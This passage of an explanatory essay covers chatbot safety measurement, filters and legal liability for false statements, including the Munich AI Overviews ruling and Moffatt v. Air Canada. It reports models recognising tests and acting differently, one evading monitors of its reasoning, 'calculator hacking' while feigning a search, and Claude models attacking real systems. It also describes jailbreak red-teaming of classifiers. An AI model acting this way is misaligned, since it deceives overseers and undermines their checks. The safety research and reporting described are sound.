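A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* set out plans to send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models and to introduce parental controls within a month. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 27, 2025) reports that the newest models stayed above 95% reliability in a test of long conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the updated GPT-5 met OpenAI's standards 91% of the time, up from 77% for the version released in August. OpenAI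 estimated that substandard answers on these subjects had fallen by 65% in real use.

OpenAI picked the conversations for their difficulty, so the remaining 9% is not the failure rate that an ordinary user faces. But the number of people affected can still be large. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users, or 1,500 per million, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. The grading standard is also somewhat uncertain, since clinicians who graded the same answers agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

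The latest changes take earlier conversations into account. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that a separate model writes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT can consult them for a limited time if a later conversation raises a serious concern. A request that looks harmless by itself may look concerning if a note records that the same person talked about suicide the day before.

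In OpenAI's tests of long single conversations, the updates raised the rate of safe responses by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so readers can't tell how many unsafe responses remain. A 50% improvement could take a model from 40% to 60% safe responses, or from 60% to 90%. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, and an error in one could lead ChatGPT to wrongly treat a user as a risk.

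Still, these updates put the escape from the mixture theorem into practice. Earlier messages still influence the answer, but OpenAI has trained the model to be more careful when the conversation shows signs of danger. The updates cover self-harm and harm to other people, but they don't help someone whom a chatbot falsely accuses of fraud.

### The arithmetic of filters

Training leaves some harmful answers in place, so providers add filters to catch them. As in medical screening, the filters are looking for something rare. Suppose a chatbot handles a billion messages, of which 10,000 are harmful. A filter that catches 99% of the harmful messages still misses 100. If it also wrongly blocks just 0.1% of the harmless ones, it blocks about a million harmless messages.

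Both error rates in this example would be respectable, yet about 99 of every 100 blocked messages are harmless. They might come from a nurse checking a dangerous dose or a novelist writing about a murder. The provider could set the filter to block more readily, which would catch some of the 100 harmful messages it misses but also block many more harmless ones. To bring wrong blocks down to the number of correct ones, the provider would have to cut the false-alarm rate a hundredfold, to about 0.001%, without missing more harmful messages. OpenAI similarly says that it has to accept some false alarms to detect a useful share of the conversations in which a user is in crisis. A lawyer who argues that a stricter filter would have been a reasonable alternative design will have to count those million blocked messages among its drawbacks.

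False statements about people are another problem. A filter can recognize weapons instructions from the text alone, but "He was convicted of fraud in 2019" is harmful if false and proper if true, and the wording doesn't show which it is. To distinguish the two, a filter would need a reliable source of court records and a way to identify which man of that name the shop owner meant. A directory could instead block every statement about criminal convictions. This might be sensible for a directory of accountants, although customers would lose true warnings along with false ones.

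### What the best filters achieve

Filters for narrow subjects have become much more effective and need much less computing power. Anthropic developed a series of them to block jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. It trained these filters on artificial examples generated from a written list of rules, which it calls a constitution. For example, the rules allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making chemical weapons.

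The first version of Anthropic's filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks in testing from 86% to 4.4% but raised computing costs by 23.7%, according to *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The original paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), measured the effect on ordinary users with 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from Anthropic's chatbot service. The filters increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

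*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which screens exchanges in two stages. The first is a detector that uses very little computation and monitors the model's internal activity in every exchange as the model writes. It passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a second filter, which uses more computation and evaluates the question and answer together. Because the detector only passes exchanges on and doesn't refuse them, it can flag them on weaker evidence. The system adds roughly 1% to computing costs.

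For a month from December 1, 2025, Anthropic tested the new system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, which would mean 500,000 refusals on a service with a billion queries. Anthropic presents this as an 87% drop from the original filters' rate of 0.38%. Cunningham and colleagues also list a version of the older design with a refusal rate of 0.073%. The drop from that rate is about a third, so Anthropic's comparison makes the new design look somewhat better.

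Anthropic tested the system by inviting outsiders to try to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions about weapons. An approach counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it produced answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The testers found one in about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts against the older design. Nobody got all eight answers from the new system at that level of detail, although expert testers with automated tools had done so with an intermediate version.

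One success in 198,000 attempts is too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Assuming the attempts were independent, a system no better than the older one would have allowed between three and four successes on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. So the test is encouraging, but doesn't prove that the new system is harder to beat. The evidence that it costs less is much stronger. Anthropic itself says no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

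These results weaken Millière's prediction of a severe trade-off. Few users would notice 1% more computing and one refusal in 2,000. But the filters achieve this on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a subject that most customers never raise and on which a provider can draw a fairly clear line. Difficult cases would come up constantly in filtering medical advice or statements about living people.

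*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) also proves that, for some models, no efficient external filter can reliably tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions, including that some calculations can't be done faster than a set time. The paper concedes that the models in the proof may be contrived, so the result doesn't show that any commercial filter must fail at a given rate, but it does rule out a general guarantee for every model. The proof applies to filters without access to the model's inner workings, whereas the first detector in Anthropic's new system has some access.

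### Why developers cannot simply read the model

Engineers can't simply find and remove whatever makes a model accuse an innocent accountant, because the model's weights are billions of unlabeled numbers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that developers do not know, at a precise level, why a model chooses certain words over others. He quotes his co-founder Chris Olah as saying that these systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers set the conditions for that growth, but the resulting structure is hard to predict or explain.

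Interpretability researchers try to explain how networks work internally. For years, many of them believed that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, the small units that make up a network. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. If that is typical, researchers have to separate these concepts before they can study the network, usually by training a second model. The sparse autoencoder that OpenAI used to find the "toxic persona" is one such model.

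In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, disputes this. He argues that researchers misread the early evidence, which came largely from an image model with a flawed architecture. He and others had found almost no easily interpreted neurons in that model's last layer, but in a version with ordinary architectural improvements, 99% to 100% were easy to interpret. He believes, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. If he is right, the outlook is much better than most of the field had assumed. But even if developers know what each neuron responds to, they still have to work out what billions of connections between neurons will produce for a prompt that nobody has tried.

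A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to get, and interpretability teams at two leading laboratories have lowered their ambitions. In December 2025, Smith and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress directly. Anthropic's team has made a similar change. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on December 3, explains that the team used to aim mainly to understand fully how neural networks work, by breaking them down into parts and describing how the parts interact. The team now concentrates on research that could help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months.

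Researchers have had more success translating a model's internal activity into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a pattern of activity in words and another to rebuild the pattern from the description alone. If the second copy succeeds, the description must contain much of the information in the pattern. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used the method to find cases where the model's internal activity indicated that it was being tested, although its written output didn't mention this. The training rewards accurate rebuilding but doesn't directly reward true explanations, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

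Lindsey says the work is urgent because developers have relied on reading a model's intermediate steps, and these are becoming a less reliable guide. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's team also investigates specific failures after they happen, including recent cases in which Claude models attacked real computer systems. Anthropic now runs monitors based on the team's translation tools on deployed models, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

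## Can a developer know in advance how often harm will occur?

The AI company could not have predicted that its chatbot would call this particular accountant a fraudster, but it could have estimated how many of every 100,000 answers falsely accuse somebody and used that rate to predict next month's total. It could have done this by counting such answers, even without being able to interpret the model's weights. Much of the legal argument depends on this difference between a single output, which may be unpredictable, and the rate of a whole class of outputs, which is often predictable.

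Suppose the true rate is three false accusations in 10,000 answers. Any single answer will almost certainly contain none. A billion answers will contain about 300,000, and if the answers are independent of each other, the total will rarely differ from that by more than about 1,100. Car insurers rely on the same effect when they set premiums without knowing which drivers will crash. A developer can predict the total in the same way if it knows the rate, but the rate is hard to find out.

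### What a clean test proves

A developer might run 10,000 test prompts and find no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent answers all come out clean is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean test leaves reasonably possible:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the statistical rule of three, a model that gives 10,000 answers without a failure in testing could still fail as often as about 3 times in 10,000, which would mean 300,000 failures in a billion uses. The rate could also be zero, and the developer can't tell which from the test. To bring the upper limit down to one in a million, the developer would need three million answers without a failure, and a person or program would have to grade them all.

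*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that, because people use these models on such a large scale, events that developers never saw in testing are likely to become prominent after release. OpenAI similarly warned in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

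### Forecasting from the worst prompts

A pass-or-fail test can give two prompts the same result even if the model would answer one harmfully once in 50 tries and the other once in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, therefore measures each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to the prompt shows a given unwanted behaviour. Researchers can estimate this by giving the model the same prompt many times. For one specific harmful sentence, they can calculate it faster from the probability the model gives each of the sentence's tokens.

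If *n* prompts have elicitation probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>*n*</sub>, the chance of at least one bad answer is one minus the chance that every answer is clean:

$$\text{aggregate risk} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1-p_i)$$

With a million prompts at one in a million each, this comes to 63%, although no single prompt looks dangerous. In practice the probabilities are very unequal, and much of the risk sits in a few prompts that a small test will probably miss. So Jones and colleagues study how the highest probabilities grow as the number of prompts grows. They write *Q*(*n*) for the elicitation probability that only one prompt in *n* reaches, and find that it roughly follows a power law:

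$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

The developer estimates the constants *C* and *k* from the test. Suppose that one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million (10<sup>−6</sup>), and one in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000 (10<sup>−4</sup>). The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, when the number of prompts grows tenfold. If the pattern continues, one prompt in 10,000 will have a probability of at least about 1 in 460, one in 100,000 about 1 in 60, and one in a million about 1 in 15. The developer could therefore predict, from a test in which the model almost never misbehaved, that some prompt will elicit the misbehavior about once in 15 tries.

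Jones and colleagues fit the curve to the ten highest probabilities in the test. They justify this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records.

To test the method, the researchers had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 prompts asking for instructions about each of 19 dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They then measured how likely two Claude models and their base versions were to give one specific harmful answer. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000 prompts, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

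Across all settings, the new method's forecasts for the single worst prompt came within a factor of ten 72% of the time. The misses were often large, and the average error was a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the prompts, was off by a factor of about 250 on average. It also underestimated the worst prompt 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. An unbiased method would underestimate half the time, so the new one overestimates more often than it should, which is the better direction of error for a safety forecast.

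A second experiment is closer to the directory's situation. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and forecast how strongly the worst of them would push Claude 3.5 Sonnet towards choices such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. On individual questions, the forecasts were off by an average of five percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. The questions were artificial and multiple-choice, but the result suggests that a provider could estimate how much trouble its customers' worst system prompts will cause without having seen any of them.

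The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the real ones, which isn't true when attackers adapt or customers find new uses. It also relies on only ten data points, so a different sample of test prompts can give a noticeably different forecast. Jones and colleagues checked its forecasts only for deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test set. They expect it to work for billions of queries, but going from 1,000 prompts to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million.

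### Rarer failures with fewer samples

Asking every test prompt thousands of times takes a lot of computing. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first tested five small open models this way, using 313 plainly harmful requests. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave only its top-scoring answer, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it answered each request 10,000 times with sampling, 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

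They then found a method that needs fewer answers. They added a pattern to the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that often gives harmful answers, then weighted each harmful answer to correct for the difference between the two versions. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times more likely than the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one-thousandth of a failure. This is called importance sampling. With 500 answers, the method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, whereas 500 answers from the original model would usually contain no failures.

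Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewording could change the probability that a request gets a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk when the next customer words the request differently. But they could use their estimates to predict the average and the worst case over requests they hadn't tested.

Three other papers contribute to the same research programme. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers more precise estimates for individual prompts, which could be used in the forecasts of Jones and colleagues. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) presents a method that works without access to the model's internals, which outside experts usually don't have. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes a way to train AI agents so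 that their worst failures can be forecast from a small sample of new tasks. If that works for commercial chatbots, developers will have some choice over how predictable their products' failures are.

### Users in distress and harmful answers

The best-known published figures are about people in crisis. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. It also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning, and that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

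OpenAI got these numbers by writing detailed definitions of the warning signs, having outside clinicians review them and estimating how often the signs appeared in real traffic. It called the result an initial analysis. Because such conversations are rare, small changes in the measurement can change the figures a lot, and some people will be counted by mistake. The categories also overlap, so their figures can't be added together.

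*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) converts the percentages to absolute numbers. With 900 million weekly users, 0.07% is 630,000 people, and 0.01% of 20 billion weekly messages is 2 million messages. The same calculation for suicidal planning gives 1.35 million people. These figures assume that the shares from October 2025 still hold.

These figures count users in distress, many of whom may have received a good answer. Hilbert's article makes this easy to miss because it gives the figures in a passage about how often AI systems fail, and its quotation from OpenAI leaves out the words "possible signs of". The figures do show that the provider of a very popular chatbot can expect to have such users every week.

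Scores on difficult tests don't measure how often a model gives harmful answers in ordinary use either. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the August 2025 version of the model gave acceptable answers in 27% of the mental health test cases and the October version in 93%, but OpenAI had chosen these cases too for their difficulty.

### Rates measured before and after release

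Since then, OpenAI has measured how often its models give unsafe answers in ordinary use, and has tried to predict the rate before release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations with the old model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies, and the share of bad ones was the forecast. After the release, the team checked the forecast by grading real conversations in the same way.

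The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5. For GPT-5.4, the team finalized its forecasts after the release but before looking at the results. The table gives unsafe answers per 100,000 in five of the 20 categories.

| Category | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| Extremism | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 | 1.3 |
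| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 | 25.1 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 | 36.5 |
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 | 92.1 |

At GPT-5.4's rate, a billion answers would include about 37,000 unsafe ones about self-harm and 634,000 in the harassment category. The measured rate of unsafe answers about mental health was 5.2 per 100,000. Dividing that rate by OpenAI's figure of 0.01% of messages would not give a valid failure rate for people in psychosis, because the two figures cover different models and months and use different definitions.

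Models fail far more often on hard tests than in ordinary use. GPT-5.4 failed 1.3% of OpenAI's difficult self-harm prompts, about 350 times its failure rate in real traffic. Hard tests were also poor at showing whether a problem was growing or shrinking. When a problem's rate changed by at least half, they correctly indicated the direction 54% of the time, compared with 92% for the simulation.

Most of the simulation's forecasts fell within a factor of two to five of the real rate. Overall, though, it was no more accurate than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. It was more useful where rates had changed, beating that assumption in eight of 11 categories for GPT-5.4. For a court, the weak overall result may matter more than the method, because it means a provider that counts its current model's failures already has a decent forecast for the next one.

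In a correction, Williams and colleagues raised GPT-5.2's recorded rate of "fabricated facts" from 74 to 267.7 per 100,000 answers, or about one answer in 370. This is the figure closest to the accountant's complaint, but it doesn't show how many of the fabrications concerned real people.

It also would not cover the directory's chatbot. The study left out business customers who connect to OpenAI's models through their own software, and users who don't let OpenAI train on their conversations. A provider may therefore know its own chatbot's failure rate quite precisely but have only a rough idea of the rate in a deployer's service, where the deployer holds the records.

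Outsiders can make rougher estimates. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent private data. An expert witness with access to the model could make a similar estimate without the provider's records.

### New uses, new models and recognised tests

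A forecast holds only for the kind of conversations it was based on. People may start using a chatbot for something new, or the provider may connect it to new tools, and old conversations contain no examples of either. A forecast can also miss very rare failures. If something goes wrong once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of including it.

The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do a sum while behaving as if it had searched for the answer. The team forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many, because the simulation hadn't reproduced ChatGPT's real working environment closely enough. The team calculates that with a perfect copy of that environment, its largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

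Copying the environment is harder when a model edits files or sends requests over the internet, because running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses, using copies of the code and records of earlier tool use. A model used to distinguish real sessions from simulated ones mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. OpenAI also used deployment simulation for GPT-6 Astra, with coding sessions from its own employees.

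Updates change the rates. The rate for hate more than tripled from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, halved with GPT-5.2, then doubled with GPT-5.4. Rates also drifted during the life of a single model, often by more than they changed from one model to the next, partly because OpenAI kept adjusting system prompts. An update can also help one group of people while hurting another. The October 2025 version of GPT-5, which did much better on mental health, gave wrong answers to 52% of the short factual questions in one test, up from 49% for the August version, according to OpenAI.

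Finally, models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own work came from a test or from real use. It labelled 99% to 100% of the conventional tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. Often the format revealed the test, for instance when a question was written in the style of an exam. GPT-5.2 labelled the simulated conversations as tests much less often than the conventional tests, because real users had written the prompts.

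Whether a model recognizes a test matters if it behaves better when it thinks someone is checking. OpenAI acknowledged in 2026 that awareness of being tested had already influenced the results of some alignment tests. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that when Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal patterns linked to this awareness, the model misbehaved more in some cases. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness explained only part of its improvement.

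OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to a summary in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who reviews these documents in detail. He expects future Astra models to be aware of every test unless OpenAI changes course. He adds that GPT-6 Astra already recognised tests without writing this in its reasoning, so a developer who relies on searching the reasoning will undercount how often the model recognises a test.

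Counting failures in real traffic after release avoids most of these problems, but some of the harm happens before it can be counted. For deceptive behaviour, OpenAI's graders also read the model's written reasoning, and Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading that kind of monitoring in some tests. Counts of harassment or self-harm instructions are less vulnerable to such evasion, because the grader can find the harm in the answer itself.

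## Is what a chatbot says the provider's own statement?

A provider doesn't have to pay for its model's false accusations if the law treats them as somebody else's statements, even when it can forecast how many the model will make. Courts have long held publishers such as newspapers responsible for what they publish, but not companies that only carry other people's words, such as phone companies. They have mostly treated search engines like phone companies, because search results show what other people wrote. No person wrote the sentence about the accountant, so he has nobody to sue unless a court treats it as a company's statement.

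### Google's AI Overviews in Munich

The most thorough ruling so far concerns AI Overviews, the summaries that Google generates with a language model and shows above its ordinary search results. A Munich publishing house and its subsidiary brought the case before Munich Regional Court I (2026). On January 20, 2026, someone searched for the publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggests. The overview began, "Yes, Verlagshaus24 (GeraMont Verlag) is known for dubious business practices". It then listed the features of the alleged scam and advised readers what to do. Six days later, another overview accused the shop of billing people for business listings after phone calls that never took place.

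The model had mixed up the publishers with other companies. Both overviews cited a law firm's warning that didn't mention the publishers. The publishers' lawyer wrote to Google on February 2. Google answered the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and pointed to an online form, which the lawyer then used. A search on February 10 still brought up much the same accusations, and on February 24 Google asked for more information. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

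On May 28 the court ordered Google to stop making most of the claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The main dispute was about Google's role. German law distinguishes between people who directly interfere with another person's rights and people who only contribute to the interference. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, put search engines in the second category. They have to act only when somebody points out an obvious violation, because people could hardly use the internet without them and they can't investigate every page they list.

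Munich Regional Court I gave three reasons for treating Google as directly responsible. First, the overviews had their own wording and structure, from the opening "Yes" to the closing advice. Second, they contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages, such as the connection with the other companies. Third, the lighter rule would have left the publishers without a remedy. They couldn't sue the owners of the linked websites, who had never made the accusations, and Google would have had to act only on violations that were obvious at first glance, which often excludes a mix-up between companies.

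The invented claims are the strongest of these reasons, because no third party had made them for Google to pass on. The court also said the 2018 decision didn't help Google, because people can still use the links to find their way around the internet without AI Overviews, and because Google can check an overview against the pages behind it without contacting their owners. The court left open whether Google has to make this check only after a complaint, because the publishers had complained by email and through the form.

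At the hearing, Google argued that sensible users know AI answers can be wrong, and that users can follow the links. The court rejected this by analogy with press law. A newspaper can be liable for a false headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article inside corrects it, because some people read only the front page. An overview also makes sense by itself, and these two carried no warning that they might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

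There is also some evidence that the links don't always help. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) cites an analysis by the start-up Oumi that found 91% of AI Overviews were correct. But the linked sources didn't support 56% of the correct answers, so a reader who followed the links often couldn't have confirmed even a true statement.

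### Stopping a statement and paying for it

The publishers asked for an injunction, an order to stop, so the court did not have to find that Google had been careless. The German text of the judgment, LG München I (2026), makes clear that this kind of order does not depend on fault, in a clause that the English translation leaves out. Damages normally do require fault, because section 823 of the German Civil Code grants them for intentional or negligent harm. Fault also matters if Google breaks the order, since a German court can fine a company only for a breach it is to blame for.

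In Germany, the accountant could therefore probably have the accusation stopped without proving that anyone was careless, but he would normally need that proof to be compensated for the business he lost. As an individual, he might also have a claim under EU data protection law, which the publishers couldn't use because they are companies.

Google argued that there was nothing left to stop, because machine learning had since revised its system, which no longer showed the texts. The court disagreed, because Google had not signed an undertaking to pay a penalty if the statements reappeared, the usual way to settle such a dispute in Germany. Even on Google's own account, the court couldn't reliably rule out that the algorithms would produce the accusations again. The unpredictability of the output therefore counted against the provider. Unlike a newspaper, which can promise not to reprint an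 article, a provider that has corrected its model can only say that a repetition is unlikely, unless it also blocks answers about that person or company.

The court rejected two of the publishers' claims. The first was about the statement that they worked with a debt collection agency. The court didn't consider this very damaging, so the publishers had to show that it was false, and they hadn't. For the more damaging factual statements, Google had to show that they were true, and reviews by unknown customers weren't enough. The publishers also wanted the court to ban the statement that they sold subscriptions and collected payments in a disreputable way. Neither overview contained it, and the court would not hold Google responsible for a conclusion that readers might draw themselves.

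Google told Reuters that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" and that it planned to appeal, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*. Because the case was about an interim injunction, an appeal could go no further than the higher regional court. The Federal Court of Justice would hear the dispute only if one side started a full lawsuit.

### A different answer in Berlin

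Four days after the Munich ruling, a regional court in Berlin rejected a claim over the same feature. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company objected that AI Overviews and AI Mode (Google's chatbot-style search) listed cheap imitations of its perfumes by reference to the brand names. To win, the company had to show that Google itself had used the trademarks. Under EU law, this requires active conduct, control over the use, and use in Google's own commercial communication.

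The court held that Google did not steer the content of the answers and only created the technical conditions for presenting what other websites had written. It also noted that the model writes a new text for every search, so nobody can reliably repeat an answer. The perfume company's claim under competition law also failed, because the company does not compete with Google (Beckmann, 2026, *LG Berlin II*).

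The courts looked for different kinds of control. The Munich court found it sufficient that Google had introduced the model and could influence its algorithms, while the Berlin court required control over the content of the answers. The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* criticises this requirement because the operator picks the model, sets its parameters and decides how answers appear on the page. This is a fair description of Google's influence over the product, but the Berlin court was applying a trademark test, which is about who directs the use of a particular brand name. It did not have to decide who is liable for a false accusation.

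The outcomes are easier to reconcile than the reasoning. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), a law firm's commentary, points out that the perfume answers largely matched the search results and linked to a source for each statement. The Munich overviews had added new accusations. On this reading, a faithful summary is still a kind of search result, but the provider is responsible as the author when the model adds something. The provider is therefore responsible for the sentences it was least likely to expect, because nobody had written them before.

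An earlier ruling fits this reading. In September 2025, a Frankfurt court accepted that Google could in principle be liable under competition law for an incorrect AI Overview. It dismissed the case because the overview was not false, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

*AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the law firm Grünecker, prefers the Berlin approach. It argues that liability for every generated answer would lead providers to block too much. This is a real drawback, since they would block true warnings too. The paper also cites an EU code of practice on AI-generated content, which emphasises transparency and risk management and doesn't treat providers as having written everything their models produce. The code is weaker support, because a code on transparency doesn't need to settle who is liable for a false statement.

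### When the model copies too well

A provider can also be liable when its model repeats a source too exactly. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced song lyrics. OpenAI argued that the users were responsible because they had written the prompts. In November 2025, Munich Regional Court I held OpenAI responsible because the prompts had been simple and OpenAI had chosen the training data and built the model.

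According to Förster (2026), a German law professor, the court found that the model had memorised the lyrics, that this memorisation was itself copying, and that OpenAI was liable for the infringing output. The court granted most of what GEMA asked for, including damages. It dismissed a further claim that the model had violated personality rights by wrongly attributing altered lyrics, as PwC Deutschland's *LG München* (2025) reports. The ruling was a first-instance decision. Rights holders have since won a second GEMA case against an AI provider in the same court, according to Advant Beiten's *AI Briefing August 2026* (2026).

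Together, the German cases leave providers fairly little room to avoid liability. A provider risks a copyright claim if its model copies protected text, and a claim like the publishers' if the model invents facts about a company. The safest answer is an accurate paraphrase with a link to its source, as in the Berlin case.

### Company chatbots

Google and OpenAI built the models they were sued over. The directory only rents one, so cases about companies that put a chatbot on their own website are closer to its position.

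The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in 2024. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The answer linked to a page on the airline's website with the real rule, which didn't allow applications after the trip. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal called this argument "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. It awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

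Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked, and the conversation took place in November 2022, when few company chatbots ran on large language models. So the case is weak evidence of how a court would treat text sampled from a language model. It does show that a company can't easily disown an answer given in its name.

A German appeal court, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, reached a similar result in May 2026, in a case described in DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). A consumer organisation complained that a chatbot on a medical practice's website falsely called the practice's owners, two doctors known on social media as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, specialists in aesthetic medicine or surgery. The court rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party, and held the doctors responsible whatever data it had learned from. It banned the false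 claims and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, so the case may give Germany its first ruling on chatbots from the highest civil court.

Whether a chatbot's statement counts as the company's own is a separate question from whether the company is liable without fault. DLA Piper treats them as one when it suggests that courts are in effect making companies strictly liable for their chatbots' statements. The Canadian tribunal attributed the chatbot's answer to Air Canada, but it also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The Hamm court issued an injunction under the law against misleading advertising. Like the Munich order, that injunction did not require carelessness. Neither the Canadian nor the Hamm decision means that a careful company must pay damages for every false statement.

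Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* overstates the agreement among German courts when it describes these rulings as part of a wider convergence, because it leaves out the Berlin ruling, which went the other way. It also cites a Hamburg decision of September 2025, which applied personality rights to something a chatbot had made up. The courts it covers used different statutes but reached similar results.

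These cases make the directory the easier target for the accountant, because it presented the chatbot's answers to the public as part of its service. It is less clear whether he could also hold the AI company responsible for the sentence. The Munich court relied both on Google's offering the feature to users and on its influence over the algorithms. Here, the directory offered the chatbot to users, but the AI company had the influence over the algorithms.

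### Section 230

In the United States, the accountant might first have to overcome Section 230, a 1996 statute that protects online services. It forbids courts to treat a service as "the publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider". It defines such a provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. If a customer posted a false review of the accountant in the directory, he could sue the customer but not the directory. To get the same protection for the chatbot's sentence, the directory would have to name someone else who provided it.

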